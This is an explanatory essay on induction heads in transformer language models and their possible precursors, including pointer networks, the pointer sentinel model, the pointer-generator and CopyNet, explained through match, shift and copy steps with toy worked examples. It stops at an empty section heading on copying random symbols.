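# Precursors of Induction Heads: Copy Mechanisms, Associative Recall, Fast Weights and Hippocampal Sequence Memory

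## What an induction head does and how it was found

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. If a text contains an item A followed by an item B, and A appears again later, the induction head raises the probability that the network predicts B. For example, once a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", a second "Mrs" makes "Dursley" a likely next word. The rule also works for pairs that never occurred in the training text, so a memorized table of common word pairs cannot explain it.

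Two papers from the AI company Anthropic introduced the idea of induction heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found these heads in very small transformers and explained from the weights how they work. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for the same heads in models with as many as 13 billion parameters. They argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from information in the prompt, without any change to the trained weights.

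The system finds the earlier occurrence of the current item (match), moves to the item after it (shift), and outputs that item (copy). Similar ideas existed well before 2021. Engineers had built networks that copy words from their input, language models that keep a cache of recent text, and networks with a separate memory to read and write. Neuroscientists had models of how the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, stores sequences. Whether any of these anticipated the induction head or only produced similar output depends on the details of the circuit, above all on how it gets from the earlier A to the B that followed.

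### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (roughly 50,000 tokens in Anthropic's small models). It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. After its last layer, it converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next token.

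Each layer in between reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. A single component uses only a small part of this channel. The models in their paper typically have 12 attention heads per layer, and each head works in 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream. The induction circuit depends on a head in an early layer being able to write information to a small part of the stream, while leaving the original token embedding more or less intact, and a head in a later layer being able to read that information.

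Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. From the stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. The query is what a position searches with, the key is what each position is searched by, and the value is what the head retrieves. To decide how much position *i* should take from an earlier position *j*, the head multiplies the query at *i* with the key at *j* (a dot product) and gets a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

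weight on *j* = e^(score of *j*) / sum of e^(score) over all positions up to and including *i*

The head weights the values by these proportions, adds them up, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at position *i*.

Different weights determine where a head takes information from and what it does with that information, so Elhage and colleagues split each head into two circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit sets the attention weights, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines how whatever the head attends to affects the logits. In an induction head, the QK circuit does the matching and the OV circuit does the copying, but neither produces the shift.

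### The two-head circuit

Copying by itself needs only one layer. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying heads. When such a head attends to a token, it makes that token more likely to come next. But in a one-layer model, the attention score can depend only on the current token, the token being scored, and their positions. The head copies earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, based on statistics fixed during training.

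This can closely resemble induction. The name "Ralph" is usually a single token when a space precedes it, but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark. Some one-layer heads, on reaching such an "R", attend back to the complete " Ralph" and predict "alph". The association between " Ralph", "R" and "alph" is stored in the weights, even though the model appears to have found the continuation in its context. The head therefore can't do the same for two tokens that have no such association.

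A single layer lacks information about neighbouring tokens. To select B *because A came before it*, a head needs the score at B's position to depend on the previous token, but a first-layer head has access only to B there. A second head, in an earlier layer, can supply the information that A came before B.

The previous-token head does this. Almost regardless of the text, it attends from each position to the one just before it and copies the identity of that preceding token into a separate part of the residual stream. The stream at B's position then encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

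The induction head, in a later layer, computes the key at each position from the preceding token instead of the token at that position. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the later head computes its keys (K) from an earlier head's output. The query encodes the current token, as usual. When A appears again, its query therefore matches the key at B's position, which encodes A, and the head attends directly to B. The OV circuit then raises B's logit.

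In the paper's notation, the relevant part of the attention score is Id ⊗ A^(h₋₁) ⊗ W. The identity, Id, leaves the query-side tokens where they are. A^(h₋₁) is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which moves each key-side token one place forward. W compares the query-side tokens with the shifted key-side tokens, and the circuit works if W gives matching tokens a high score. When there is no match, an induction head mostly attends to a special token at the start of the text. The value there is small, so the head adds little to the prediction.

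As a toy example of the arithmetic, let the vocabulary be a, b and c and the text be "a b c a". Each token has its own dimension in a one-hot embedding, so a is (1, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0) and c is (0, 0, 1). The dot product of two tokens is then 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are different. Suppose the induction head's weights scale this up so that a match scores 5. The query at the last position is a.

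| Position | Token | Key (the preceding token) | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | b | a | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | c | b | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | a | c | 0 | 0.007 |

Since e^5 is about 148.4, the share of position 2 is 148.4 / (148.4 + 3), or about 0.98. If the values are also one-hot, the head's output is 0.98 parts b, 0.013 parts a and 0.007 parts c, so the network predicts b.

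Without the previous-token head, each key encodes the token at its own position. The query *a* then matches positions 1 and 4, which get about 0.497 of the attention each, and the output is 99% *a*. The head repeats the current token instead of continuing the sequence. It differs from an induction head only in that an induction head's keys are shifted by one position, so each key encodes the previous token.

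The toy circuit also cannot choose between tokens that share a predecessor, because it matches on only one preceding token. In "a b a c a", b and c both follow a, and each receives about 0.495 of the attention. Trained models can do better. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a head that attends further back than the previous token, presumably so that an induction head can match on a longer stretch of text.

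### The second route: pointer arithmetic on positions

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of another way to get from token A to token B in GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to every token embedding, which encodes where the token stands in the text. The stream therefore contains position information for each token, and heads can copy this information just as they copy tokens.

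In "a b c a", this route starts at position 4, where an earlier head matches the current a to the previous a at position 1. It copies the position embedding "1", but not the token's identity, into the stream at position 4. The induction head uses this embedding to form its query, which is called Q-composition, and shifts the "1" to a "2". The query then matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there and copies b.

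With suitable embeddings, a matrix multiplication can easily add one to an address. Sinusoidal position embeddings encode a position much as the hands of several clocks running at different speeds encode a time. Moving one place forward turns each hand by a fixed angle, regardless of where it pointed before, so the same rotation matrix works for every position. The 2021 paper uses this property to explain how an ordinary head can attend to a fixed relative position. Pointer arithmetic applies the same rotation to an address that another head has looked up.

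The small models in the two Anthropic papers cannot use this method. They add position information only when they compute queries and keys, so they never add it to the residual stream. Models with rotary embeddings, a popular alternative that rotates queries and keys according to position, have the same restriction. All of these models can still use K-composition.

The two routes differ in when the shift takes place. K-composition uses a **shift at storage**, in which the network labels each item with its predecessor before any lookup, so a match lands directly on the successor. Pointer arithmetic uses a **shift at reading**, in which the lookup finds the earlier occurrence itself and a further operation then moves one place forward. Shift at storage requires labelling every position, including the many that no later query will match, but after that a plain search by content is enough. Shift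 at reading needs no such preparation, but it does need a memory with ordered positions and a way to move from one to the next.

Given "a b c a", both predict b, so nobody could tell them apart by their predictions alone. The same is true of an older system whose output happens to look like induction. To tell the difference, one has to know how the system is built or examine its internal workings.

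### Evidence from small models

That evidence exists for the smallest transformers. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models, which leave out the layers of ordinary neurons (MLP layers) that make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. This is a drastic simplification, but it reduces the network's calculation almost entirely to matrix products that researchers can multiply out and read.

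For their behavioural test, they drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, so that any token was equally likely to follow any other, and repeated the resulting sequence three times. In the repetitions, the suspected induction heads attended to the token that had come after the previous copy of the current one. A skip-trigram like the one that completes "Ralph" could not produce this pattern, because statistics learned in training do not help on such a sequence.

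The weights provided a second test. Multiplying all the matrices in the OV circuit between a token and the logits gives a single large matrix, whose entries are the amounts by which attending to each token raises or lowers each logit. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If attending to a group of tokens raises the logits of those same tokens, the matrix has a corresponding positive eigenvalue. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying. In the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head, they are a sign of matching. When the researchers plotted their heads by both measures, all the induction heads were in the corner where both are strongly positive.

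Elhage and colleagues raise the concern that this is circular, since they first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition and then found K-composition in them. They reply that a large term need not be positive and that nothing in the selection favoured positive OV circuits, which seems right. They also concede that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it should be copying, so the eigenvalue statistic measures copying only on average. Together, the statistic and the random-token test make a good case, better than either would alone.

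However, one of their diagrams was wrong. It showed how strongly each second-layer head draws on each first-layer head, measured by the Frobenius norm (an overall size) of the product of their matrices. The researchers' software reordered the factors to save computing time, which is harmless for eigenvalues and traces but changes the norm. The calculation responded very strongly to the link between an induction head and a previous-token head and filtered out most other links, so the model looked simpler than it was. The original text described a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction did not change the importance of the previous-token head.

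In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a test of how well the A B … A rule describes real induction heads. His group trained its own two-layer attention-only models and found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. It then replaced each head's attention scores with an idealized version and compared the resulting increase in loss (the model's prediction error) with the increase from removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, attending to exact A B … A matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

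About a quarter of the induction head's contribution is still unaccounted for at that point. The previous-token head is as simple as the theory describes. The induction head roughly performs induction but also does something more, part of which may be looser matching. The Redwood group observed that the induction head's OV circuit sometimes copies to tokens with similar meanings.

### Evidence from larger models

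Researchers could not read induction heads off the weights in this way in models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore redefined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). This definition can be applied to a model of any size, but it does not distinguish a head that shifts at reading from one that shifts at storage.

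They used it to follow 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the average loss at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits) in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot build the circuit, showed neither change unless the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include the previous token's key.

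The strongest evidence comes from running the small models with one head's output set to zero and measuring the change in the in-context learning score. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. The researchers kept every attention pattern as it had been in the intact model, so removing a previous-token head would not disturb the induction head's matching. The test therefore measures only what each head itself contributes to the output, not the effect of the whole circuit.

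Olsson and colleagues had no such knockouts for large models. They grade their evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium and correlational for large models. They acknowledge that the correlation could arise because the network learns in that window to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one product of the change, and other, unidentified combinations might account for much of the in-context learning. The full-scale models also had only about 15 snapshots over the whole of training, which makes a coincidence in time weaker evidence.

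Some heads in a large model go beyond literal repetition. In a passage given in English, French and German, one head of a 40-layer model attended to the word in an earlier language that corresponded to the next word. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also passed the random-token test, though the translation head's copying score was only 0.20, against 0.89 for a head that copies literally. So the same head can also match A with something merely similar to A, in a network whose earlier layers may already have represented similar things similarly. These hand-picked examples make it plausible that a copying circuit could support more abstract learning,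 but they don't show how often it does.

Outside Anthropic, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural criterion to publicly available models and found candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. There is no longer much doubt that the heads exist, and the debate has been about how much they explain.

### Later work on in-context learning and on training

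The strong claim now has less support here. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task shared by a set of examples (such as giving antonyms) rather than a particular token to copy. When they disabled each kind in 12 language models, performance on tasks specified by a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, and more so in larger models. However, many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help a model learn the more complex mechanism.

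In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin and colleagues (2025) tested that suggestion by training a model without counting its error on any token that an induction head could have predicted correctly. This removed nearly a third of the tokens from the training signal and most of the reward for copying. The model had fewer and weaker induction heads than an ordinary model, but it did about as well on tasks where the answer does not appear in the prompt. So literal copying does not seem to be a necessary stage on the way to more abstract in-context learning, even if it is the usual one.

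Neither result contradicts the 2022 experiments on small models. Those experiments measured how much easier late tokens are to predict than early ones, which is different from measuring performance on a task defined by a few examples. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, so a copying circuit is bound to help predict late tokens. The comparison with earlier systems depends on the narrower claim that transformers reliably form a circuit that matches, shifts and copies.

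In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat and colleagues (2025) examined why training produces this circuit. They used a minimal task and a modified transformer, simple enough to analyse mathematically, and proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the model's parameters. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length. The setting is far removed from a real language model, but it shows that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce error) can find the two-head arrangement by a short and orderly path, without anyone specifying it.

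### The discovery, and the earlier work its authors discussed

The contribution notes in the two Anthropic papers credit Chris Olah with discovering induction heads and with first finding what the group called the "induction bump" in a two-layer model. A language model's loss normally falls more and more slowly during training. The bump is a brief period early in training when the loss falls faster again, and it occurs in models with at least two layers. Olah had the idea of checking which individual tokens accounted for the change.

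Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the tokens whose predictions changed involved repetition. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". A mechanism that predicts whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token should make this mistake, so the error is as much evidence for the mechanism as the improvement is. The name "induction head" refers to inductive reasoning, here the inference that because B followed A before, it probably will again.

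Neither paper presents the circuit as descended from an older copying or memory system. The related work that Elhage and colleagues discuss is mostly about interpreting neural networks: the earlier "Circuits" project on vision models, visualizations of attention heads beginning with those of Llion Jones, studies linking heads to grammatical structure, and the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. They say that their mathematical observations are mostly not new. They do discuss some architectural ancestry, tracing the residual stream back to highway networks and LSTMs from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group.

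Olsson and colleagues come closest to naming a precursor of the behaviour. They note that previous-token heads were already widely known from studies of transformers. They also find induction somewhat similar, in retrospect, to attention in machine translation and speech recognition, where a network attends to the word it is about to translate or the stretch of audio it is about to transcribe. They add that the usual diagrams hide this similarity by labelling each step with the word the decoder produces instead of the word it has just received as input.

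Their list of 51 references contains no work on pointer networks, copying networks, cache language models, Neural Turing Machines or other memory networks, fast weights, or the hippocampus. The group found the circuit by studying trained models, and nothing in its published account visibly draws on those traditions. Earlier work may still have contained the same mechanism, since two groups can arrive at the same procedure without reading each other. Checking this requires comparing the procedures themselves.

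### The test for each earlier system

The comparison uses the same three steps throughout.

- **Match:** does the system find an earlier occurrence of the current item by comparing contents, or does it get there by some other means?
- **Shift:** does it move from that occurrence to the item that came next?
- **Copy:** does it output the item it finds there, including one it has no learned expectation about?

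Many systems copy or match, but that alone does not show that they work like an induction head. A one-layer transformer using the "Ralph" trick, for example, attends to an earlier token and produces the right continuation without locating an earlier occurrence of the current token.

Three further questions are what supplied the shift to the successor, whether the procedure was designed or learned, and whether anyone looked inside the system to confirm what it was doing. In the small Anthropic models, a previous-token head supplied the shift when information was stored; in GPT-2, there is evidence that a rotation of position embeddings supplies it when information is read. In an older system, the shift might instead have come from a wire, a rule in the program, or the way the experimenter laid out the data. The transformer's designers provided attention and a means of representing position,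 and the model learned the procedure through training on next-token prediction. Researchers read the circuit in the weights of two-layer attention-only transformers and tested it by intervention, but for the larger models the identification rests mainly on behaviour.

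## Pointer networks: attention that selects an input to output

In 2015, two researchers at Google Brain and one at Berkeley built the pointer network, which could produce output only by copying items from its input. They made it by slightly changing an existing design for machine translation. Six years later, Anthropic described the induction head, which also copies from its input.

### From attention to pointing

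The translation networks of the time were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector, the hidden state, using each new item and the previous state. An encoder RNN read the source sentence, and a decoder RNN wrote the translation starting from the encoder's final state. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that compressing a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector was hurting the translation of long sentences. Their encoder keeps a separate vector for every source word. Before each output word, a small network scores these vectors against the decoder's state, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the decoder receives the weighted sum. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from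 17.82 to 26.75. The best models also stopped getting worse as sentences got longer.

The decoder still had to choose each word from a fixed list of 30,000, using a blend of several source vectors. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, dropped both the list and the blend. If e_j is the encoder's vector for input *j* and d_i is the decoder's state at step *i*, their network computes

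u_j = vᵀ tanh(W₁e_j + W₂d_i)

probability that output *i* is input *j* = e^(u_j) / sum of e^(u_k) over all inputs *k*

where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned. This is the attention calculation from machine translation, except that the attention weights are now the answer. An input of 500 items has 500 possible outputs, so one network can handle inputs of any length. The idea came from looking at a trained model. Vinyals and colleagues had given an ordinary attention network a geometry problem, and they noticed that its attention was already pointing at the correct answer in the input.

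Unlike an induction head, which has to learn to copy, a pointer network copies by construction, so its copies are exact even for items that never appeared in training.

### Three geometry problems

Vinyals and colleagues tested the network on sets of random points in a square, generating a million training examples. The first task was to list the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points, in counter-clockwise order. With 50 points, a plain encoder-decoder built from LSTMs (a widely used type of RNN with gates that control what it keeps) found exactly the right polygon in 1.9% of cases. Adding attention raised this to 38.9%, and the pointer network reached 72.6%. A single pointer network trained on sets of 5 to 50 points also worked, to a degree, on much larger ones:

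| Points in the test set | Polygon exactly right | Area of the true hull covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 1.3% | 99.2% |

Area is a lenient measure, because missing a corner that lies almost on a straight line between its neighbors barely reduces it. Most of the network's mistakes involved such points. Still, the network covered 99.2% of the hull's area on inputs with ten times as many points as any it saw in training, so it had learned something about hulls.

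The second task, Delaunay triangulation, divides the point set into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. The network solved 80.7% of the five-point problems and 22.6% of the ten-point problems exactly. With 50 points it never produced a fully correct triangulation, though it found 52.8% of the triangles.

For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, its tours had a length of 2.88 for ten cities, against an optimum of 2.87. Exact solutions for 50 cities required too much computation, so the researchers trained the network on the output of approximate algorithms. It slightly outperformed the weakest algorithm when trained on that algorithm's tours (6.42 against 6.46), but did worse than the strongest when trained on the strongest's tours (6.09 against 5.79). A network trained only on 5 to 20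 cities did well up to about 30 but poorly beyond that, with tours of 7.66 for 50 cities. For all these results, the researchers restricted the search to valid tours, because for more than 20 cities the network otherwise failed to produce one in at least 10% of cases.

None of these tasks requires the match or the shift of an induction head. The decoder receives the last point it selected as its next input, so it has a "current item". But the correct next item depends on geometry, and the order of the input is arbitrary. In one of the paper's examples, with ten points, the correct hull is 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 2. A network that found point 4 in its input and moved one place forward would select point 5 instead of point 3. Attention does compare contents here, but training determines what it compares, and the formula doesn't favour an earlier occurrence of the current item.

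### Pointing into recent text

In text, what followed a word last time is a good guide to what will follow it now. In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) added a pointer to an LSTM language model, so that it could either copy one of the last 100 words or choose from its ordinary vocabulary. They wanted the model to be able to produce a new person's name two paragraphs after it first appeared, which an LSTM alone could do only by carrying the name in its hidden state until then.

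The model keeps the hidden state h_i from each position in the 100-word window. From the latest state, h, it computes a query and compares it with all of them:

q = tanh(Wh + b)

a₁, …, a₁₀₀, g = softmax(q·h₁, …, q·h₁₀₀, q·s)

p(w) = g × p_vocab(w) + sum of a_i over the positions where the word is *w*

The sentinel s is a learned vector that receives attention along with the words in the window, and the gate g is its share of that attention. When no word matches the query well, most of the attention goes to the sentinel, and the model relies on p_vocab, the LSTM's usual prediction. Similarly, an induction head that finds no match puts its attention on the first token, where it has little effect.

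Merity and colleagues measured the model's performance in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, the model scored 70.9. The same LSTM without a pointer, listed as "Zoneout + Variational LSTM" after the two methods used to keep it from overfitting, scored 80.6. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that the group compiled for the purpose, the pointer model scored 80.8 and the same LSTM without a pointer scored 100.9. The best alternative in that comparison, another LSTM, scored 96.3, which is still 15.5 points worse than the pointer model. This is a large gain from about 424,000 extra parameters in a model of about 21 million.

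The gain was largest for rare words, as expected if the pointer was copying names. The model also used the pointer for some common words, including units of measurement, "billion" and "said".

### Can a recurrent state replace the previous-token head?

The pointer sentinel model gives the weight a_i to the word at position *i*, and the state h_i already encodes that word. Suppose the text is A B … A. The latest state encodes the second A, so a search for similar states would find the earlier A and predict A again, as a transformer does without its previous-token head. To predict B, the query has to match the state at B's position based on the fact that A came before B.

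A transformer needs an earlier attention layer to put information about B's predecessor at B's position. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) points out that storing this information takes up room in the hidden state even when it doesn't help predict the next token.

In a recurrent network, the state at B's position can carry a trace of A without attention, because the network computes h_i from word *i* and h_(i−1), which has just taken in word *i* − 1. Bahdanau and colleagues relied on something close to this when they wrote that RNNs tend to represent recent inputs better, so that each encoder vector concentrates on the words around its position. They stated this as a known tendency and did not measure it.

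A toy recurrent network shows how the pointer could use the trace. Its state has two halves, one for the current word and one for the previous word. At each step, the network moves the first half into the second and writes the new word into the first. For the same text, "a b c a", the four states are (a, –), (b, a), (c, b) and (a, c). If the query is the latest state, it scores 1 at position 1, 0 at positions 2 and 3, and 2 at position 4, so the model predicts another *a*. If W instead moves the current word into the second half and discards the rest, the query becomes (–, a), which scores 1 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, so *b* gets the largest weight.

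This would be a shift at storage, in which the recurrence labels each position with its predecessor. W would translate "the current word is a" into "the previous word was a", and a search by content would then find the successor. Merity and colleagues introduced W for a different reason, to keep the latest state from matching itself too well, but it is well suited to this translation. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, noted that the pointer sentinel model has to learn a transformation between present and past states, while their neural cache model does not.

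There are reasons to think that training could produce this arrangement. Merity and colleagues propagated the prediction error back through all 100 steps of the window, so a failure to find B could change what the network stored at B's position. Olsson and colleagues ran the closest experiment, although they ran it on transformers. In their "smeared key" models, each key was a mixture of the current and the previous token's keys:

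new key at *j* = σ(α) × k_j + (1 − σ(α)) × k_(j−1)

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This change let one-layer models learn in context and made deeper models do so earlier in training. So a crude trace of the previous token in the key is enough for a transformer to learn in context. An LSTM's state mixes its inputs in a more complicated way and over more steps, so the result applies to LSTMs only by analogy.

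The examples that Merity and colleagues published are harder to interpret. In one, the text reaches "dressed like gen." and the pointer goes back 97 words to "gen. douglas", but the right answer is "noriega". This looks like induction, and an induction head would make the same error. In another, the model predicts the name after "mr." by pointing 65 words back to "rosenthal", where the preceding word is "bruce" rather than "mr.". When the correct next word is "retailers", the pointer spreads its weight over "retailers", "investments", "chains" and "institutions", all of which would fit.

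A simpler mechanism could explain all three. The state after "mr." may encode that a surname should come next, while the states at earlier surnames encode that a surname has just occurred. By matching the two, the pointer would find a suitable surname without using the word before it. *Putting words in context* (2019) lends this some support. It reports that in LSTM language models, lower layers hold more about the current word and higher layers more about the next one, and the pointer takes its query from the top layer. "Gen. douglas" fits this explanation as well as it fits induction, since the sentence needed a general's name there.

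No known published test decides between them. Merity and colleagues plotted where the attention went and how far the gate opened, but they did not examine what the states contained. One could train a probe, a simple classifier, to recover the previous word from the state, as *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) does for two of Meta's Llama models. Even a successful probe would not show whether the pointer uses that information. A better test would be the repeated random sequence used on induction heads, where suitability gives no clue. If the pointer still found the successor, the recurrent state would very probably be performing the function of a previous-token head. Until someone runs such a test, we can say only that the 2016 pointer sentinel model could have matched, shifted and copied.

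### The pointer-generator network

The best-known application of pointing is a summarizer. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, combined an encoder-decoder with a pointer into the article it was summarizing:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × sum of the attention on every occurrence of *w*

The network uses the decoder's state, its latest input and the attended part of the article to compute p_gen, the probability of generating a word instead of copying one. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, adding the pointer raised the ROUGE-1 score (word overlap with a human summary) from 31.33 to 36.44. The summaries were still repetitive, so See and colleagues added "coverage", which keeps a running total of the attention each position has received and penalizes the network for returning to the same position. Coverage raised the score to 39.53, just below the 40.34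 obtained by taking the article's first three sentences.

The trained network copied heavily. At test time p_gen averaged only 0.17, and the network reproduced whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, against 1.3% in the human summaries. To copy a sentence, the network must get from each word to the next. It could have the information to do this, since the encoder's vector for each word can carry traces of its neighbours and the decoder receives the word it has just written. See and colleagues did not investigate whether the network used this information. A recurrent encoder does not seem to be a handicap. *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism* (2021) cites a comparison by Klein and colleagues, who found no significant difference in copying between recurrent and transformer encoders.

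Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Copying Networks*, considered word-by-word copying unreliable because a network that decides at every word whether to copy may drop part of a phrase or insert an unrelated word in the middle. Their network instead points to the start and end of a phrase, and the program copies the whole phrase in order. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, had already tried another remedy. Their model, CopyNet, gives the decoder the source position of the previous output word.

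## CopyNet: finding the last copied word and moving one step right

Gu and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and Huawei, built CopyNet for replies and summaries that have to repeat part of their input exactly. If someone writes that her name is Chandralekha, a polite reply includes the name, but a network with a fixed vocabulary may not contain it. A pure pointer network could copy the name but not write the rest of the reply. CopyNet can do both, and it has a built-in step that looks up the last output word in the source. This step makes it much more similar to an induction head than earlier pointer models were.

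### Two modes in one softmax

CopyNet is an encoder-decoder with attention. Its encoder has two RNNs, one reading the source from left to right and the other from right to left. The vector h_j joins their states at position *j*, so it can encode the word at that position, some information about the words on both sides, and the position itself.

At each step, the decoder's state s determines a score for every word in the vocabulary (generate mode) and for every position in the source (copy mode):

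generate score of word *w* = o_w · s

copy score of position *j* = tanh(h_jᵀW_c) s

p(w) = [e^(generate score of *w*) + sum of e^(copy score of *j*) over the positions *j* that hold *w*] / Z

Here o_w and W_c are learned, and Z is the sum of the exponentials for both modes. A source word outside the vocabulary has only the copy terms, and a vocabulary word that doesn't occur in the source has only the generate term. Copying and generating compete directly through Z, without a separate gate. A higher copy score at any position increases Z and so lowers the probability of generating. The network doesn't need labels for which words to copy, because training tends to raise the correct word's copy score when that word occurs in the source.

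### The selective read

Besides the usual inputs of an attention decoder, which include the embedding of the word it has just output, CopyNet's decoder receives the selective read:

ζ = sum of ρ_j h_j over the source positions *j* that hold the last output word

ρ_j = copy probability of position *j* at the previous step / total copy probability of all the positions that hold that word

If the word doesn't occur in the source, ζ is zero. If it does, the selective read retrieves the vector stored there, even when the decoder generated the word from its vocabulary instead of copying it. A generated word can therefore lead into a copied passage.

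Gu and colleagues explain how this could let the network copy a whole phrase. Suppose ζ is concentrated on position *l*. If h_l encodes its location, the decoder's state update can turn *l* into *l* + 1. The new state then gives position *l* + 1 the highest copy score, the decoder outputs the word there, the selective read retrieves h_(l+1), and the cycle repeats. Ordinary attention can search the whole source by content, which the network needs when it starts a phrase or jumps to a distant one. Gu and colleagues call this combination hybrid addressing. Neural Turing Machines have an explicit operation for moving along their memory, but CopyNet has no such operation, so its decoder has to learn to add one to a location.

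### An example with a repeated word

In this example, the source is "the cat chased the dog", and the decoder has just copied "chased" and then output "the". The probabilities are made up, but the calculation follows the formulas above.

| Position | Word | Copy probability when "the" was output | Weight in the selective read | Weight after one step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 |
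| 2 | cat | 0.05 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3 | chased | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | the | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 5 | dog | 0.05 | 0 | 0.86 |

The remaining 0.15 belongs to the generate mode. Position 4 has a higher copy probability than position 1 because the decoder had just copied from position 3. The selective read keeps only the two positions that hold "the" and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, so position 4 gets 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. If the decoder has learned to move one place to the right, it now gives "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

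An induction head that matches on a single token would give "cat" and "dog" equal attention, since both follow "the". CopyNet can choose between them because its copy probabilities carry over its place in the source from the previous step. Gu and colleagues report that ρ is often concentrated on one of a word's several occurrences. Carrying over a place doesn't help much when the decoder doesn't have one yet, as when it generates "the" at the start of a summary. The copy probabilities then depend on the decoder's state at that point.

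### What is built in and what is learned

CopyNet has a built-in matching step, which checks whether two words are identical, and a built-in copying step, as in any pointer network. It has to learn the shift one word to the right during training. If the location account is right, this is a shift at reading, since the move comes after the lookup.

This closely resembles the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues found evidence for in GPT-2. CopyNet's selective read corresponds to the head that looks up the position, and its state update and copy scores correspond to the induction head that moves that position forward by one.

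However, the encoder also gives the decoder other ways to find the next word. Because of the right-to-left RNN, h_l already contains information about the next word, so the selective read may supply that word's identity without any arithmetic on locations. The left-to-right RNN also puts information about word *l* in h_(l+1), so the decoder could instead search for the position whose predecessor is the last output word. That would be a shift at storage, as in the toy recurrent network for the pointer sentinel model. On ordinary text, all of these methods can produce the same output.

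### Copying random symbols

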